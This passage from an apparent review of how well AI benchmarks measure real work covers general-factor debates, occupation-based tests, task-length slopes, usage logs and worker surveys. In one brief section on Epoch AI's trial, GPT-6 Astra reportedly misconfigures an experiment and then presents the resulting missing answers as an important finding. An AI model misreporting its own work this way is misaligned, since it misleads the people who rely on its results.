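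Near-duplicate benchmarks also strengthen the first factor. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight in their method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoided this by keeping one version of each benchmark, which makes their strong first factor more convincing.

### Two readings of the general factor

In August 2026 Epoch AI gave two possible explanations for the correlations. One is that models have a real common ability, like IQ in people. The other is that companies improve models in many domains at once through largely separate work, such as buying training data for each domain. Burnham had earlier called these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, and pointed out that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both.

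The two explanations lead to different predictions about a domain that nobody tests, such as the work of court clerks. If there is a common ability, a model with a higher index should be better at this work even if its developer has never thought about court clerks. If the gains are separate, the index could rise by ten points while performance on clerks' work stays the same. That performance would improve once a developer paid for suitable training data, so progress would depend on which customers developers want to attract.

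Burnham treats Claudiness as weak evidence that models improve separately in different domains. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests separate gains, though they might buy the data even if skills also spread between domains. GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots came without any gain in its overall score on Artificial Analysis's index, which fits separate gains better than shared ones.

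An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea that a common ability underlies scores on different benchmarks. They gave all 61 models the same extra training on each benchmark's practice examples before testing them on it. One factor then explained 85% of the variation in scores, up from 69%, and two benchmarks ranked 87% of model pairs the same way, up from about 76%. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from unequal preparation. The remaining differences between models largely followed how much computation developers had used in their original training.

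The models in this experiment were small, and most of the tests were multiple choice. The method also required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, which an untested domain is unlikely to have. For such a domain, the lower agreement found without extra training is the better guide.

Krakauer traces a third possibility to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability if each test uses many small skills and the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent skills of equal importance and each benchmark uses 70 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks will share 49 skills on average and correlate at 0.7. Now suppose an untested task also uses 70 skills, most of them outside these 100. If it shares only ten with a given benchmark, it will correlate with that benchmark at only 0.14. On this account, a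 benchmark score predicts performance on a new task to the extent that the two use the same skills, however strong the general factor is among existing benchmarks.

### When the factor extends to untested tasks

The condition for using the factor on a new task can be written as an equation. Let model $m$'s score on task $t$ be

$$s_{mt} = a_t + b_t G_m + e_{mt}$$

where $G_m$ is the model's position on the general factor, with the average model at zero. $a_t$ is the average model's score on the task, $b_t$ is how much scores rise with the factor, and $e_{mt}$ is the part of a model's score that the factor doesn't explain.

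The factor can rank models on an untested task if $b_t$ is positive and large compared with the variation in $e_{mt}$. Predicting the level of success also requires knowing $a_t$, which cannot be inferred from correlations. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on one test and 6%, 7% and 8% on another, the two tests correlate perfectly, even though scores on the first are ten times as high. Predicting a trend requires knowing $b_t$, and works only if $a_t$ stays the same as developers start or stop training models for that kind of task.

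Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning uneven across tasks, although the *ADELE technical blog* calls it inconsistent to believe both. A single factor describes differences between models. All models could be good at proofs and bad at loading dishwashers, and one factor could still explain every difference between them.

Correlations among tested tasks can't show that the condition holds for an untested one. Any values of $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the new task are compatible with the existing scores, because none of those scores depend on them. The values for tested tasks would indicate what to expect from the rest if benchmark makers had drawn their tasks at random from the target population, but they chose tasks partly because they were easy to grade. If every benchmark in the data is graded automatically, the data can't show whether $b_t$ is smaller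 for work that needs human judgment. Predicting $b_t$ from a task's features has the same problem unless some of the tested tasks share those features.

Burnham suggested testing directly whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general factor. Researchers would need many models, as well as tasks that the models haven't trained on, which are hard for outsiders to find. If ten models show a correlation of 0.6 between the factor and the new task, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 40 models it runs from 0.35 to 0.77, but testing that many on work that needs human graders is expensive.

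## Tests that draw tasks from lists of occupations and real projects

Researchers need to test neglected kinds of work to find out whether benchmark scores carry over to them. Some groups now build such tests by drawing tasks from a list of occupations or a collection of finished jobs before working out how to grade the results. These tests cover more of the economy than most earlier ones, but each still leaves some work out. The best scores on them have ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

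### GDPval and its redrawn version

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks cover most of the activities that US labour statistics list for these occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public.

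*ShellBench* (2026), which introduces a test of everyday computer tasks, reports that experts grade GDPval by comparing a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI also offers an automatic grader for the public tasks. Because the experts' grades are relative, a model can beat a professional's poor report even if a manager would send both back.

GDPval leaves out physical work, and its instructions supply much of what an employee would have to find out. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context, so the score depends partly on how much context the instructions give.

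In 2025 the best models' work was approaching the quality of experts' work. The table gives the scores of five newer models on the public tasks and on Mercor's private ones.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's new tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
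| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |

Six of the ten pairs of models change order. Some of this is probably chance, because the top four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks, and a pass rate of 85% on 220 tasks would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. But four of the six reversals involve Claude Fable 5, whose public score is well below those of the other four.

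Claude Fable 5 lost only about half as much as the other models. Overfitting could explain this, since a model trained less on material similar to the public tasks would lose less on new ones. Harder tasks alone would explain it less easily, though the new tasks might happen to suit that model. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits when public tests look unreliable, and outsiders can't inspect its private tasks.

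### Finished projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in 23 fields of remote work. People judged whether a client would accept an AI agent's version of each project. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. About 46% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. These scores are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to current agents.

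GDPval's results, which came out at about the same time, were much more favourable. Both tests use real work and human graders, so drawing tasks from real work does not by itself determine how high the scores are. Much of the difference may come from the standard each test sets, because beating a professional's work in some comparisons is easier than delivering a whole project that a client would pay for.

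Freelance projects are also a selected sample. The client has to describe the job well enough for a stranger to do it, so work that depends on inside knowledge or daily contact with colleagues seldom goes to a freelancer.

Human grading is expensive, which limits how often anyone can repeat these tests. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test from real projects that a program could grade. They divided the digital occupations in O\*NET into 55 fields, and more than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark had 1,490 tasks at its release in June 2026, of which 150 were public and 323 were awaiting final checks. Sun and colleagues also mapped 16 earlier benchmarks onto the 55 fields and found that 13 fields had no tasks in any of them.

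These tests still favor tasks that can be graded objectively. Sun and colleagues reject proposals such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because nothing about the result can be checked objectively. They accept a proposal to rebuild an existing game in the same software, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. The accepted task is long and realistic, but the original game's designers have already made all the creative decisions.

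Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to score anything. For example, if a design for a machined part would make the cutting tool collide with something, the score is zero however accurate the rest is. A minority of tasks use a language model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about images or video. Reviewers send a task back for redesign if the only way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

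At launch the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest of three tiers and none of the 38 in the hardest. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. Across five different agent programs, GPT-5.5's score ranged from 19.1% to 24.0%. Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier as the tasks on which most agents score zero, so it probably reflects the common practice of choosing tasks that current models fail.

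By late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped fund the benchmark. The new version has 122 public tasks, which seem to be easier on average than the 147 on an archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the archived leaderboard and 43.4% on the new version, while GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% and 42.6%. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% is therefore a better estimate of progress since June than the rise to 45.9%.

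The new version covers all 55 fields, but with few tasks in each. Business, computing and health have 19 tasks each, while law and education have two each. A model's success rate in law can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the benchmark supports claims about digital work in general much better than claims about any one profession.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that starting from the whole economy is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is reasonable for tracking where the most expensive models will matter, but it changes the target population, so a high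 score would not be evidence of how well a model does an estate agent's work.

### One employer's own work

A test can also draw its tasks from a single workplace. Anson Ho tried to hand over his job at Epoch AI to AI, and proposed that other people test AI on tasks they regularly do and repeat the test as models improve. Epoch AI argued that this was worthwhile because ordinary benchmarks kept running into the same bottlenecks. It has since expanded his trial into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports.

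Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

Epoch AI graded the models' work by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI could safely hand over a task only if a model scored 100%. It would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

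One failure shows why the last 35% matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader could give credit for the code, analysis and presentation even though the conclusion was wrong.

Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If that task had stayed in with a score of 100%, an average of 65% over 11 tasks would have risen to about 68% over 12, and one task instead of none would have been ready to hand over. Removing mastered tasks makes AI look worse here, as it does in ordinary benchmarks.

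In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its general capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. The tasks in this sample have more context and are judged more strictly than those in the others, but all eleven come from one small research organisation. Eleven tasks from a hospital or a law firm could give quite different results.

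### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

The broadest of these samples comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked people to rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The study had four steps:

1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept 11,768, or 62.6%, for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time.
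2. GPT-5 wrote examples of these tasks. Each example was about 150 words long, contained all the necessary information and required only a written answer. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which this didn't work.
3. Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in at most 700 words.
4. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that the example was realistic, rated the five answers from 1 to 9, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The raters did not know that AI had written the answers.

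A rating of 7 means the answer is just good enough for a manager to use without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks. The July version uses 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks.

In the July data, 60.0% of the answers were at least good enough, 49.7% were at least average and 27.0% were better than average. Law had the lowest success rate of any job family, with 49.8% of answers at least good enough. These averages include old and small models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

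Wider sampling therefore doesn't always lower the estimate. *Agents' Last Exam* and the MIT study both start from O\*NET, yet the best system passed 24.0% of the tasks in the first at launch, and a mixture of older models passed 60.0% in the second. Tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* require the finished files from a project that took days, while those in the MIT study require only a page or so of text.

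Because of the 10% screen, the success rates cover only the parts of jobs where text is useful. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest rate of any job family, at 69.0%, but that figure does not cover the repairs themselves. If the models would have failed at every task that GPT-4 removed, and the tasks rated so far are typical of those it kept, the success rate across all of O\*NET would be about 38%, counting each task equally. Mertens and colleagues say that their results do not cover all human work, and that their examples leave out tasks that involve opening and editing files, using software or talking with people repeatedly.

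### Comparing the slopes

The MIT study's main finding concerns how success changes as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

where $p$ is the probability that an answer is good enough and $T$ is the time a person would need. The slope $\beta$ is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. It was −0.31 in Mertens and colleagues' first version and −0.27 in July.

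If the slope is steep, better models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a given length. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the slope is shallow, success rates rise gradually on both short and long tasks. They call this a rising tide.

METR's time-horizon curves are much steeper. Their average slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, and a tenfold increase is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, doublings. The equivalent slope is therefore

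$$-0.6 \times 3.32 \approx -2.0$$

Mertens and colleagues also fitted their own curve to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08. The table shows what each slope implies for a system that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length and then attempts tasks ten times as long.

| Data and method | Slope per tenfold increase | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, first version | −0.31 | 52% |
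| MIT, July version | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's data, refitted by the MIT group | −1.08 | 34% |
| METR's average slope | −2.0 | 17% |

The two figures for METR probably differ because METR fits a separate curve for each system, while the MIT group seems to have fitted one curve to all of them. A single curve fitted to both strong and weak systems is flatter than the curve for each system. For example, if two systems have time horizons of 1 minute and 100 minutes, and each has a slope of −2, their average success rate is 74% on one-minute tasks, 50% on ten-minute tasks and 26% on 100-minute tasks, which is a slope of only about −1.05.

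Combining systems doesn't explain why the MIT slope is so shallow. When Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model, most slopes were no steeper than the combined one, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. The real difference between the MIT and METR slopes is therefore at least fourfold, and closer to sevenfold with separate curves.

### Why the slopes differ

Neither METR's very short tasks nor errors in time estimates explain the difference in slopes well. METR's data include tasks that take a person only seconds, while few of the MIT tasks are that short, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but to turn −1.08 into −0.27, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, like guessing half an hour for a job that takes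 nearly three hours. Smaller errors could still explain part of the difference.

The success threshold doesn't explain it either. Requiring a rating of 9 instead of 7 cuts the success rate from 60.0% to 27.0% but makes the slope slightly shallower, at −0.21.

The kind of work is a more promising explanation, and Mertens and colleagues consider it potentially more important. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite solutions, whereas much of the work in O\*NET is open-ended. But the field can't be the explanation, because computer and mathematical occupations have a slope of −0.29 in the MIT data, almost the same as the average. The slope for personal care changed from −0.93 in the first version to −0.39 in July, so small differences between fields may well be noise.

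What may matter is how many steps depend on each other. In a model that Mertens and colleagues offer as one possible interpretation, a task that takes time $T$ has

$$N = N_0 T^{\gamma}$$

steps that must all go right, and the slope is proportional to $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, a task that is ten times as long has ten times as many such steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, it has only 1.8 times as many. A long computer program may be closer to the first case, because one bug can stop everything that follows. A long report may be closer to the second, because a weak paragraph in one part does little harm to the others.

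The format of the MIT examples probably also removes much of the difficulty of long work. Half of the ratings concern tasks that take a person at least 2.75 hours, and a tenth concern tasks of 25 hours or more, yet the instructions are always about 150 words long. In a 25-hour job, a person may spend most of the time gathering information, checking it and dealing with problems. The example supplies the information, so the model does only the last part of the job, which need not be much harder than the last part of a short job. Mertens and colleagues point out that the 700-word limit on answers should hurt performance most on long tasks and so make the slope steeper. They are right about the limit, but the short, complete instructions should make the slope flatter.

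The graders could also have flattened the curve, more plausibly by missing mistakes than by giving ratings unrelated to quality. Someone reading an answer on a screen may not notice a wrong figure that would cause trouble later, and if long tasks have more of these hidden mistakes, long tasks in particular would be rated too generously. Human graders are not always lenient, however. The maintainers in METR's study were stricter than the automatic tests, but they were reviewing code for projects they knew well. For ratings unrelated to quality to reduce a slope of −2 to −0.27, they would have to make up about six in seven of all ratings. This seems far too many, especially since the researchers had already discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

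Of these explanations, the form of the task seems the most likely to account for most of the difference, though lenient grading of long answers may also contribute. Researchers could check this by giving agents the same O\*NET tasks with the original files and software, and asking the same workers to grade the results. If success then fell steeply with length, the short written examples would explain the shallow slope. If the slope stayed shallow, METR's steep slope would seem to come from using software and research tasks with definite solutions.

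### What a shallow slope does to time horizons

When success depends little on task length, a small change in the standard for success changes the time horizon a lot. In the first version of the MIT study, the leading models of mid-2024 had a 50% time horizon of about three hours if answers only had to be good enough, but nine minutes if they had to match an average worker's. METR's estimates for the same period were 8 to 15 minutes, about level with the second figure but far below the first.

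Doubling times have the same problem. In the July version, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than most of METR's estimates. But with a slope of −0.27, doubling a task's length lowers a 60% success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a gain of about 2 points doubles the time horizon. With METR's slope, a system would have to improve from 60% to about 73% on tasks of the same length to double its time horizon.

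For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which was 8 to 10 percentage points a year for leading models. If that trend continued on the log-odds scale, models would succeed at 88% to 97% of these text tasks by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The trend is also based on only about five quarters of model releases, ending in August 2025.

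## Usage logs as a sample of tasks

AI companies keep usage logs, which are records of the requests people send to their systems. These logs contain many more tasks than any benchmark. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. A logged task doesn't have to be gradable or one that current models fail, so logs avoid most of the filters that benchmark makers apply. But users' choices about which tasks to submit also filter the sample.

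### From conversations to task shares

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe how OpenAI turned its logs into data:

1. The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each.
2. A program removed personal details.
3. GPT-5-mini read each message, with up to ten earlier ones as context, and labelled its topic, its purpose and the O\*NET work activity it matched.
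4. The researchers analysed the labels without reading any messages.

The model needs the context because a message such as "10 more" is meaningless without the user's previous request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. The sample leaves out business accounts, deleted conversations, and users who said they were under 18 or had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages.

Anthropic publishes similar data in its Economic Index. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million exchanges from the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic used Claude to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether Claude's own work had succeeded. Microsoft's study of its Copilot chatbot, *Working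 with AI* (2025), also used a language model to match conversations to O\*NET activities, and found that creating, processing and communicating information were the most common kinds of work.

The dates of a sample also affect which tasks it contains. Anthropic's earlier editions each covered a single week, but it has sampled conversations every day since the June edition (Anthropic, 2026). Personal requests rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from November would have missed almost all of that tax work.

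Outside researchers can't inspect these company logs, so they rely on public collections. The best known is WildChat, about a million conversations with a free chatbot whose users agreed to make them public. Chatterji and colleagues used it to check their labels against human judgment. People who know their conversations will be public are unlikely to paste in a confidential contract, so WildChat probably contains less office work than private logs.

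WildChat also supplied the 1,024 tasks in WildBench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues built in 2024. A language model grades the answers using a checklist for each task. Lin and colleagues dropped requests that several models had all rated as easy, so although the tasks are real, their mix differs from what users asked for.

### How requests differ from benchmark tasks

Claude's logs, like benchmarks, contain a lot of software work. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API traffic. In Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT sample, only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. They attribute the difference between their results and an earlier Anthropic study's partly to the two companies' users and partly to that study's exclusion of conversations unrelated to any job.

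In more than three-quarters of messages, ChatGPT's users want practical guidance, information or help with writing. In about 10% of all messages, they want tutoring or teaching. Writing is the most common use at work, at about 40% of work messages. Two-thirds of all writing requests are to change a text the user has supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Few of these requests have a single correct answer, whereas most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score.

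Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. They classed 49% as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking for a piece of work such as an email or code, and 11% as expressing a view or feeling. Agent benchmarks test mainly requests for work, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a model gives advice, which is much of what people want from a chatbot.

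Usage logs also cover more kinds of work than benchmarks do. Appel and colleagues found over 3,000 O\*NET tasks in Claude.ai conversations, about three times as many as Mercor's 29 benchmarks cover. The two groups used different rules to match tasks, so the ratio is approximate. Those 3,000 tasks are only about 16% of the O\*NET list.

### How users select tasks

Users can bias a log by favouring tasks the system can do, just as benchmark makers can bias a score. Suppose an AI system can do 500 of an office's 1,000 tasks, and the staff know roughly which ones. If they submit 300 of those 500 tasks and 100 of the others, the success rate in the log will be 75%, although the rate across all 1,000 tasks is 50%.

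Appel and colleagues warn that their own figures have this problem. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API exchanges. If users had the same three-to-one preference as the office staff, the success rates across all the tasks they might have submitted would be about 40% and 24%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it can't be calculated from logs because they contain no record of the tasks people didn't submit.

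How users respond to success and failure also changes the success rate in a log, even if the system stays the same. Suppose people try 100 kinds of task once each, and the system can do 50 of them. If they then submit nine more tasks of each kind that worked and give up on the rest, the log will contain 500 successes in 550 requests, or 91%. If they instead retry each failure three times without success and don't repeat the tasks that worked, the log will contain 50 successes in 250 requests, or 20%.

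Success rates in logs are therefore a poor guide to which fields are easiest for AI. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 78% of requests about everyday life but only 61% of requests about software. It also estimated that users could have done 96% of the everyday tasks by themselves, compared with 82% of the software tasks. People seem to bring harder problems when they ask about software. Appel and colleagues also point out that a better model might not raise the success rate, because users may respond by giving it harder work.

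People who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's polling. If a consultant writes the difficult half of a report and has AI format the other half, the log records the successful formatting but not the consultant's writing. Software can divide work further. Anthropic (2026) reports in its March edition that the coding tool Claude Code breaks a job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks.

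This may be one reason success falls only slowly with task length in Anthropic's data. In the API sample, it fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On METR's average curve, a system that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would succeed at about 27% of tasks five times as long. Appel and colleagues' fitted line for the API reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours. Their line for Claude.ai reaches 50% only when extrapolated to 19 hours. People can correct mistakes during a chat, so the 19-hour figure describes what a person and Claude can do together. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone on software tasks, reaches 50% at about two hours.

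### Differences between users

The mix of tasks depends heavily on the product. In November 2025, 74% of API exchanges were for work, compared with 46% of Claude.ai conversations. On ChatGPT's consumer plans, the share of messages about work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the decline continued to the end of 2025. Work messages still more than tripled between those two Junes, but personal messages grew about eightfold.

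Consumer logs also miss much of the newest kind of work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* covers business customers, whom Chatterji and colleagues left out. In June 2026, the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the tokens (short pieces of text) that these customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined, and a sample of consumer chats from that month would include none of Codex's output for them.

Usage limits affect which model people use for which task. In February 2026, paying Claude.ai users used Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational tasks. Opus uses up a subscriber's allowance faster, so people have a reason to save it for difficult work. A difference between two models' success rates in a log would therefore partly reflect how difficult their tasks were.

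Appel and colleagues also found differences between countries, with coursework most common in those with the lowest income per person and personal use most common in the richest. Some researchers now collect conversations directly from users in countries that the companies' totals describe poorly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same title as OpenAI's, covers conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels so that readers can compare the results with the companies' reports.

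In Anthropic's February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or about 3 points higher when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. The longer-term users may have learned to write better requests, but Anthropic notes that people who got poor results may have left before six months, in which case they would not be in the log.

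### Judging success without knowing the outcome

A usage log usually ends when the user stops typing, so it doesn't show whether anyone sent the email or ran the code. Researchers use three substitutes for this information.

The simplest measure of user satisfaction is a rating, such as a thumbs up or down. Few users rate answers, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Follow-up messages are available for more conversations. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate users' satisfaction from the two messages after each request. By both this measure and users' own ratings, requests for information or advice got better results than requests for a piece of work. This could mean that ChatGPT is better at giving advice, or that people notice a broken program sooner than they notice bad advice.

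Anthropic uses a model to judge from the conversation whether Claude completed the task. Appel and colleagues compared the model's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback. They found that a simple question worked better than a complex one. They are confident that the measure is directionally accurate but don't treat it as exact.

A judge's mistakes can distort measured progress as well as the measured level of success. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real successes but also accepts 30% of failures. If the true success rate rises from 50% to 70%, the measured rate will rise from 60% to 72%, so a gain of 20 points will look like 12. The judge also has little information. METR's maintainers, who could read the whole project, rejected many patches that had passed every test. A model that sees only a conversation can't check how a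 program fits into code that the user never pasted in.

### What surveys of workers add

Surveys can reach people who don't use AI. The most detailed survey so far is in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a Washington Center for Equitable Growth working paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). It covered nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker gave an occupation, saw its ten most important O\*NET activities, and marked which ones they did and which they regularly used AI for.

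The respondents in Bick and colleagues' survey belong to an online panel that people join voluntarily and that pays them for each survey. The survey is therefore not a probability sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection, although Bick and colleagues describe it as nationally representative. They weighted the answers to match government figures for age, education, occupation and other traits, but people who take paid online surveys may still be quicker to try AI than others of the same age and occupation. Any such bias is probably small, because another survey that drew home addresses at random produced a similar estimate of ChatGPT use.

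By May 2026, 45% of workers used AI in their jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the study. A separate survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the share was in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of 2025. The results for single activities are more useful. At least a fifth of the people who did an activity used AI in more than 40% of activities, but more than half used it in fewer than 3%.

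Whether a task reaches an AI system depends heavily on who is doing it. In Bick and colleagues' data, the activity alone accounts for only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the activity and the worker together account for 44%.

Bick and colleagues also compared their results with the three companies' logs. The table shows what share of all AI use each source assigns to four activities, which are the most common in each source.

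| Activity | Worker survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Find information in paper or digital sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Direct organizational operations or activities | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Across all 332 activities, the survey's shares correlate at only 0.11 with ChatGPT's, 0.34 with Claude's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The logs also correlate weakly with each other, at 0.08 to 0.38.

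Much of the disagreement seems to come from the labels. Only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing as an activity, because O\*NET treats most editing as part of something larger, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A paragraph and a request to improve it usually don't show whether the user is a lawyer or a scientist, so the classifier labels the task "edit". Anthropic's survey of its users suggests the same problem. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions matched management tasks.

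A few such catch-all activities account for most of the difference in Bick and colleagues' comparison, and they lower the correlations. When the activities are ranked from most to least common, the correlations rise to 0.62–0.69 between the logs and to 0.35–0.57 between the survey and the logs. The logs are therefore fairly consistent about which activities are common, but the exact shares are unreliable, which matters for anyone who wants to weight benchmark scores by them.

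Even perfect labels would not make a log's shares match the shares of work that AI assists. Bick and colleagues express the share of conversations about activity $t$ as

$$c_t = \frac{w_t \, u_t \, m_t}{\sum_k w_k \, u_k \, m_k}$$

where $w_t$ is the activity's share of all work, $u_t$ is the share of that work for which people use AI, and $m_t$ is the number of conversations each use takes. Suppose scheduling is 10% of a firm's work, people use AI for a fifth of it, and each use takes one conversation. Debugging is 2% of the work, people use AI for half of it, and each use takes four conversations. AI then assists twice as much scheduling as debugging, but the log contains twice as many conversations about debugging.

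The survey also has weaknesses. It depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, covers only ten activities per occupation, and doesn't distinguish between using AI for an activity every hour and using it once a week. It also doesn't measure whether the AI did the work well. It is better than a log for finding out how widely people use AI for a given activity, but gives less detail about what they ask for.

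### Current demand and undelegated tasks

Usage logs are the best available evidence of what a product's users want from it now. A developer can see how people word their requests, how much background they leave out, and how often they want advice instead of a finished document. Benchmark makers can use the same information to write more realistic instructions. When a developer wants to measure how well a system serves its current customers, the logged requests are the target population, so a random sample of them has no selection bias.

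Logs are much less useful for studying tasks that nobody yet delegates, because a task can be missing for several reasons. Workers in Bick and colleagues' survey reported no AI use for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients, which a chatbot can't do. But only 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, although a common measure of what language models can do predicted 61%. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and the cost of errors hold these workers back. A log has few requests from medical secretaries and none for driving a truck, but it doesn't show that the reasons differ.

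Larger samples of requests would probably not fill these gaps soon. Almost every O\*NET task in Anthropic's million Claude.ai conversations from February 2026 had already appeared in an earlier sample. The share of occupations in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed near 49%, even though many new and more casual users had joined. Someone has to test AI on the remaining tasks to find out whether it can do them.

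## Reweighting scores and predicting untested tasks

Researchers can only estimate success on untested tasks from the scores they have. Every estimate depends on assumptions about how the untested tasks resemble the tested ones. Weak assumptions leave a wide range of possible answers, which stronger assumptions can narrow to a single number, but that number may be badly wrong if the assumptions are wrong.

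### Worst-case bounds

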